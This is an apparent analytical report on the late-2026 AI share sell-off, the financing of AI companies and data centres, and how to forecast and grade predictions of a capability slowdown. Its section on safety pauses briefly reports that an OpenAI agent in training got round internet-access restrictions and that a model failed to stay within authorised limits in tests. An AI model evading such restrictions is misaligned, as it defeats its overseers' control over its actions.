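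A developer may have a better model than the public has seen. For example, OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. thezvi reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing that the public models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace, apart from one jump, but the unreleased models are not. The public score is still the best choice for the main question because everyone can check it. Forecasters can add a second question about the best result that an outside evaluator has reported for any model, released or not.

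Better test scores may also fail to carry over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly since June than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both can be true, because a success rate can double and still be far below 80%. OpenAI collects this data itself, and its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve, so the figures would be a weak basis for the main question. They are useful as a second measure if the forecaster chooses the success rate and task length beforehand.

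The last problem is that the capability window opens only a year after the investment window, and the effects of a cut may take longer to appear. Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that a change in compute affects progress at once, but note that in reality there must be some delay. If chips under construction keep arriving for two years, even a window from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030 would cover only the start of the slowdown. A forecaster can ask the same capability question again for the following two years, so that finding no slowdown in the first window doesn't settle the matter too early.

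### Grading old predictions

Many people have predicted something like "the AI bubble will burst by the end of 2026 because the models have stopped improving". This contains three claims: that AI shares or investment will collapse, that progress has stalled, and that the stall will cause the collapse. A fair grader judges each claim against its own evidence. A correct prediction about share prices earns no credit on capability, and someone who rightly expected better models every year gets no credit for having thought the shares were a good buy.

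Suppose a commentator gave each of the first two claims an 80% chance, and shares then crashed while the models kept improving. Such forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

| Claim | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
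|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares crash | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Progress stalls | 80% | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

Always answering 50% earns a score of 0.25. The commentator did very well on markets and very badly on technology, so readers have good reason to listen to their next warning about shares but little reason to trust their view of the next model. The stall never happened, so it cannot have caused the crash, and the third claim fails along with the second.

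A forecaster sometimes gives one probability for a combined claim, such as 40% for a crash and a stall together. Each part must then have at least that probability, because two events can't happen together more often than either happens. If progress doesn't stall, the grader can treat the forecaster as having given a stall at least a 40% chance. If the forecaster gave no number, the grader can only mark each part right, wrong or too vague to judge.

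A Manifold question on *AI 2027* has separate entries for the scenario's claims about revenue and about ability. One entry is on whether the leading AI company's revenue exceeds $45 billion in calendar year 2026. Another covers the claim that AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, which the creator decided to judge by whether there is an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a different and probably harder test, since a junior engineer does much that no degree teaches. The creator was still adding such rules months after betting had begun. A grader who has to interpret an old prediction should write down the interpretation before looking at the results.

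Deadlines should be applied just as strictly. A prediction of a bust by 2030 is neither right nor wrong in 2026, even if shares have already fallen. Someone who has predicted a crash every year since 2023 should get a grade for every year, not only the year the crash came.

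## Judging the sell-off of autumn 2026

By early December 2026, technology shares had been falling, with interruptions, for two months, and investors had recently demanded a yield of almost 18% to hold CoreWeave's bonds. But the largest cloud companies still planned to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, and developers had released better models in November than in September. By this report's definitions, this is a sell-off with a credit squeeze for weaker borrowers, but not yet a financing bust. It is too early for a loss of funding to have affected capability.

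### From October's record to December's relapse

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached its record high on 6 October, according to Fakti.bg (2026), and the Nasdaq Composite peaked the same month. Neoclouds were among the first to fall, because rising interest rates made investors doubt that these companies could keep borrowing. The big technology companies then published their quarterly results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October after it reported disappointing search revenue and a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow, according to Singh.

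In early November, the Democrats won the midterm elections decisively, and voters in many places backed limits on data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, 11.9% below its record (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive over a personal scandal that also led lawmakers to ask whether restricted chips had reached China. He denies passing on confidential information. In the week to 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 23% and the Nasdaq fell 10% to 22,618, about 18% below its October record. On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, Nvidia's shares rose 31%, and the Nasdaq rose 6.5%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat*.

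By 3 December the Nasdaq had regained more than 40% of its losses. It fell again on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and other reports suggested that Nvidia would have to postpone a regulatory filing. Two hours before the close that day, the index was at 24,187, about 12% below its record, according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York* (2026).

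There was no fall in interest rates to soften the sell-off. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.84% on 5 November to about 5.08% on 4 December, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026).

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of the lost market value cover different companies and periods. The Nasdaq-100 lost about $2.3 trillion on 5 November. Croucher puts the loss at more than $4 trillion for all Nasdaq companies in the week to 20 November. An AFP article in Daily Sabah gives the same figure for seven large companies over about six weeks. These losses overlap, so adding them would count some twice.

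Reports of how much Anthropic raised in its stock-market flotation differ for another reason. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and seven technology companies bought shares privately at the same price. Some existing shareholders also sold shares, and the banks running the sale had an option to buy 147 million more. Readers can reconcile the totals using the closing statement of 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

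| What the figure includes | Amount before fees |
|---|---|
| Public sale without the banks' extra shares | $81.3 billion |
| Public sale with the extra shares | $93.5 billion |
| Anthropic's part of that public sale | $91.6 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | $26.0 billion |
| Public sale without the extra shares, plus private sale | $107.3 billion |
| Public sale with the extra shares, plus private sale | $119.5 billion |

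Anthropic itself therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees. Its shares closed at $97 on their first day, 19 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). On 25 November they traded well below the offer price of $83, and by 3 December they were 45% above it. The fall below the offer price gave the new shareholders a paper loss, but Anthropic had already been paid.

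### Who can still raise money

CoreWeave's bonds due in 2030 yielded about 15.2% on 10 November, according to CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts*. By 25 November, its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost about $11.35 a year on 10 November. Assuming, as is common, that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a 19% chance of default each year, or roughly 60% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

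CoreWeave has ruled out only one kind of new borrowing for now, unsecured debt, which no particular asset or contract backs (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts on 10 November that loans tied to specific customer contracts would pay for most of the construction needed to meet existing orders, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. CoreWeave also raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $2 billion, so the range is now $37 billion to $39 billion.

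CoreWeave has little room for delay. It had about $4.1 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for less than four weeks of building at the pace of the previous three months, when it spent $14.5 billion on capital projects. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) reports that CoreWeave expected another $9 billion from customers' deposits and advance payments within three months, which would cover about eight more weeks. Interest already took 23% of its revenue.

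Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The money from its new shares could cover that year's payments and leave about $47 billion before fees. Its annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's sales times twelve, was $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. But about a fifth of the money from the new shares came from the seven technology companies, several of which sell Anthropic chips or cloud services.

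OpenAI is more exposed. It ended November with $50 billion in annualised revenue, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Hindustan Times, 2026). It has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which is about $175 billion a year if spread evenly to the end of 2030. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is unlikely to run out of money this winter. But it is seeking $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

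### Spending plans and delayed projects

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Financial Times counted $207 billion, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Most of the difference is probably Amazon's leases, which Fitzgerald includes. Fitzgerald also compared the companies' spending plans for 2026 and found hardly any cuts by late October.

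| Company | Plan in January ($ billion) | Plan in July ($ billion) | Plan in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |

Microsoft said it had lowered its figure because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News describes the $170 billion as spending for the year to June 2027, so adding it to the other figures may combine spending from two different 12-month periods.

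For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. United Daily News puts Alphabet's spending above $300 billion, but Alphabet's finance chief promised details only with the next quarterly results. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

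These plans have an important weakness as evidence because the hyperscalers announced them in late October, before the elections and the worst week of the sell-off. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts were trimming their spending forecasts by 12 November, although companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. Fund managers don't set these budgets, but they can sell their shares in companies that ignore their views.

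The project delays have mostly had practical causes. Nebius, a neocloud building capacity for Microsoft in Vineland, New Jersey, now expects to deliver just over half of it by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027. Jolyen (2026), in *Nebius Plans $45 Billion AI Infrastructure Spending Despite Microsoft Project Delays*, reports that Nebius blamed the site's operator for shutting down temporary generators before their replacements were ready. Nebius still plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, and expects to cover most of that with advance payments and loans secured on its assets.

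IREN, another neocloud, has moved a revenue target into 2027, and Microsoft is reviewing its dealings with such suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If the review made Microsoft less willing to sign long contracts, neoclouds would lose the security their lenders now want, and a construction problem could become a financing problem. The new limits on data centres might also stop projects that already have funding. Intrator says the elections have not affected CoreWeave, because its planned sites are far enough along with permits and construction, but he has an interest in reassuring lenders.

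### What this means for the supply of chips

Installed compute is probably still growing quickly, but Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold growth in a year mostly reflects purchases from before the sell-off, so it cannot show the effect of later cuts.

Microsoft's accounts show that its capital spending rose about 30% in a year, to $45.2 billion in the third quarter. The share spent on short-lived assets such as chips rose from half to about three quarters, so spending on those assets nearly doubled, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion. A forecaster who looked only at total spending would have underestimated how many chips Microsoft was buying.

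The earlier invented industry, in which chips improve by 35% and owners retire 15% of them each year, gives a rough idea of how large a spending cut would have to be to matter. The table applies the same assumptions to the four largest hyperscalers, taking their 2026 spending as $730 billion. The last column uses the proportional rule, under which progress slows in line with the growth of compute, and defines the old pace as the progress that continued 70% growth in spending would bring.

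| Spending in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Growth in installed compute | Progress compared with old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.24 trillion | Up 70% | 2.2 times | 100% |
| $1 trillion | Up 37% | 2.0 times | 84% |
| $730 billion | None | 1.7 times | 63% |
| $335 billion | Down 54% | 1.2 times | 25% |

If hyperscalers held their spending flat in 2027, investors who had counted on a trillion dollars would call it a disaster, and progress would slow noticeably. Progress would slow to the threshold for a capability winter only if spending fell to about $335 billion, less than the four companies spent in 2025, and stayed low enough for two years. The model leaves out delivery times and assumes that research keeps its share of the chips, so a much smaller cut in the industry's spending could push an independent laboratory that is short of cash to the threshold.

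### The models released since October

In November, Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 on the ECI and 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, both well above GPT-6 Astra's scores from September.

GPT-6.2 had a more mixed reception, and the Wall Street Journal's sources blame it for much of OpenAI's lost momentum. That is weak evidence about the field, since Anthropic had just set a record, but customers who find OpenAI's new model unimpressive can buy Anthropic's instead.

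These results show that progress had not stalled before the sell-off, but not whether a shortage of money will slow it, because developers had already paid for most of the research behind the November models when shares began to fall. The capability test should therefore start from Fable 5.2's score, not September's. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach about 201 in November 2028. A score below 187 at that point would mean a capability slowdown, and a score below about 181 would mean a capability winter.

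### Pauses for safety

Flat scores in early 2027 might have nothing to do with finance, because developers slowed some of their most advanced work in 2026 for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In late September it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent in training got round restrictions on internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic also said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

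At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month pause across the whole field would reduce the gain by a little over 2 points. That could easily make one quarter look flat, but it would only lower the expected two-year gain from 28 points to about 26. Pauses alone would have to stop all progress for about 17 of the 24 months to bring the gain below 8 points. The pauses therefore make short-term readings unreliable but affect the two-year test much less, unless developers or governments agree to a far longer slowdown.

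A forecaster can also compare developers. A shortage of outside money should slow OpenAI more than Google, which has advertising revenue. A safety pause would slow the companies that had announced one, even well-funded ones such as Anthropic. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all slowed at once without announcing pauses, a shared technical problem or an electricity shortage would become a more likely explanation.

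Safety may also have affected finance, though this is only speculation. If the September pause delayed or weakened GPT-6.2, it may have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue and, through the report about that revenue, to the fall in shares on 4 December.

### A verdict on financing, a panic, or the start of a drought

Croucher argues in Newsweek that investors were judging how companies finance AI, not AI as a whole. He points out that Nvidia's shares fell even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled, to $115.8 billion, and that government bond yields were close to 5%. Evidence from the credit markets mostly supports his reading, since investors punished indebted neoclouds hardest. Sales figures support it too. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that in the third quarter Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48%. But his reading doesn't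 explain everything, since Alphabet's shares, for example, fell in October partly because of its search business.

The technology analyst Dan Ives, whom Croucher quotes, called it a "panic driven sell-off" and thought selling was a mistake. He blamed the elections, Huang's resignation and the Federal Reserve's rate increases. The rebound on 23 November, the day Huang returned, supports his view, because the Nasdaq recovered more than half of the previous week's loss although AI companies' debts and earnings prospects had hardly changed. But panic does not explain the whole autumn well. CoreWeave's bonds fell further after Huang's return, and high interest rates impose a real cost on companies that have to borrow.

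A third group expects AI companies to run short of money. NDTV Profit (2026) predicts that funding will run out in 2027, when suppliers such as Nvidia stop financing their own customers, and that only a handful of AI companies will survive. Kyle Rodda of Capital.com told Reuters that investors feared weak sales would reduce investment. OpenAI's flat revenue is the best evidence for this view. Nvidia has also promised to be more selective about supporting customers, but it bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, so supplier financing had not stopped by then. Even if NDTV Profit is right, the surviving companies might take over enough chips and staff to keep improving their models.

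None of these commentators' arguments depends on technical progress stopping. Some investors seem to be selling shares because AI is improving. Shares in the software companies Guidewire and UiPath both fell about 10% before the market opened on 4 December, after the companies gave disappointing forecasts. AWP's *Aktien New York Ausblick* (2026) connected the falls with growing fear that AI will replace their products. A fall in the Nasdaq can therefore reflect both doubt that AI will be profitable and a belief that it will soon be more capable.

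Croucher's reading best fits the evidence up to early December, if one allows for Nvidia's separate troubles. The prediction that funding will dry up is harder to judge, because the hyperscalers have not updated their plans since the market's low point.

### Dates that could change the verdict

| Date | What to look for | How it would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates | An increase would raise the cost of new loans for neoclouds |
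| Late January to early February 2027 | Hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027 | A total below $730 billion would mean that investment had started to fall |
| Mid-February 2027 | CoreWeave's advance payments and new loans | If either failed to arrive, the credit squeeze would be stopping construction |
| End of June 2027 | The delayed capacity in New Jersey | Another delay for lack of money, not power, would suggest a wider bust |
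| November 2027 | Best ECI score, about 187 on the old trend | A score below 177 would be on course for a capability winter |
| November 2028 | Best ECI score, about 201 on the old trend | A score below 181 would mean a capability winter |
| Early 2029 | Capital expenditure in 2027 and 2028, adjusted for inflation | If both years were below half of 2026, there was a financing bust |

If Epoch AI recalculates the ECI scores, a judge should add the same number of points to Fable 5.2's new score.

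The spending plans due in January and February deserve the most attention because they will be the hyperscalers' first since the November low. A cut by Meta alone would make the fund managers' prediction correct but would barely change the total if Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending by as much as they have suggested. If all four companies cut their plans and also reported falling demand for cloud services, a financing bust would become much more likely. If they cut their plans while customers were still waiting for chips, the more likely cause would be lenders' reluctance or local opposition.
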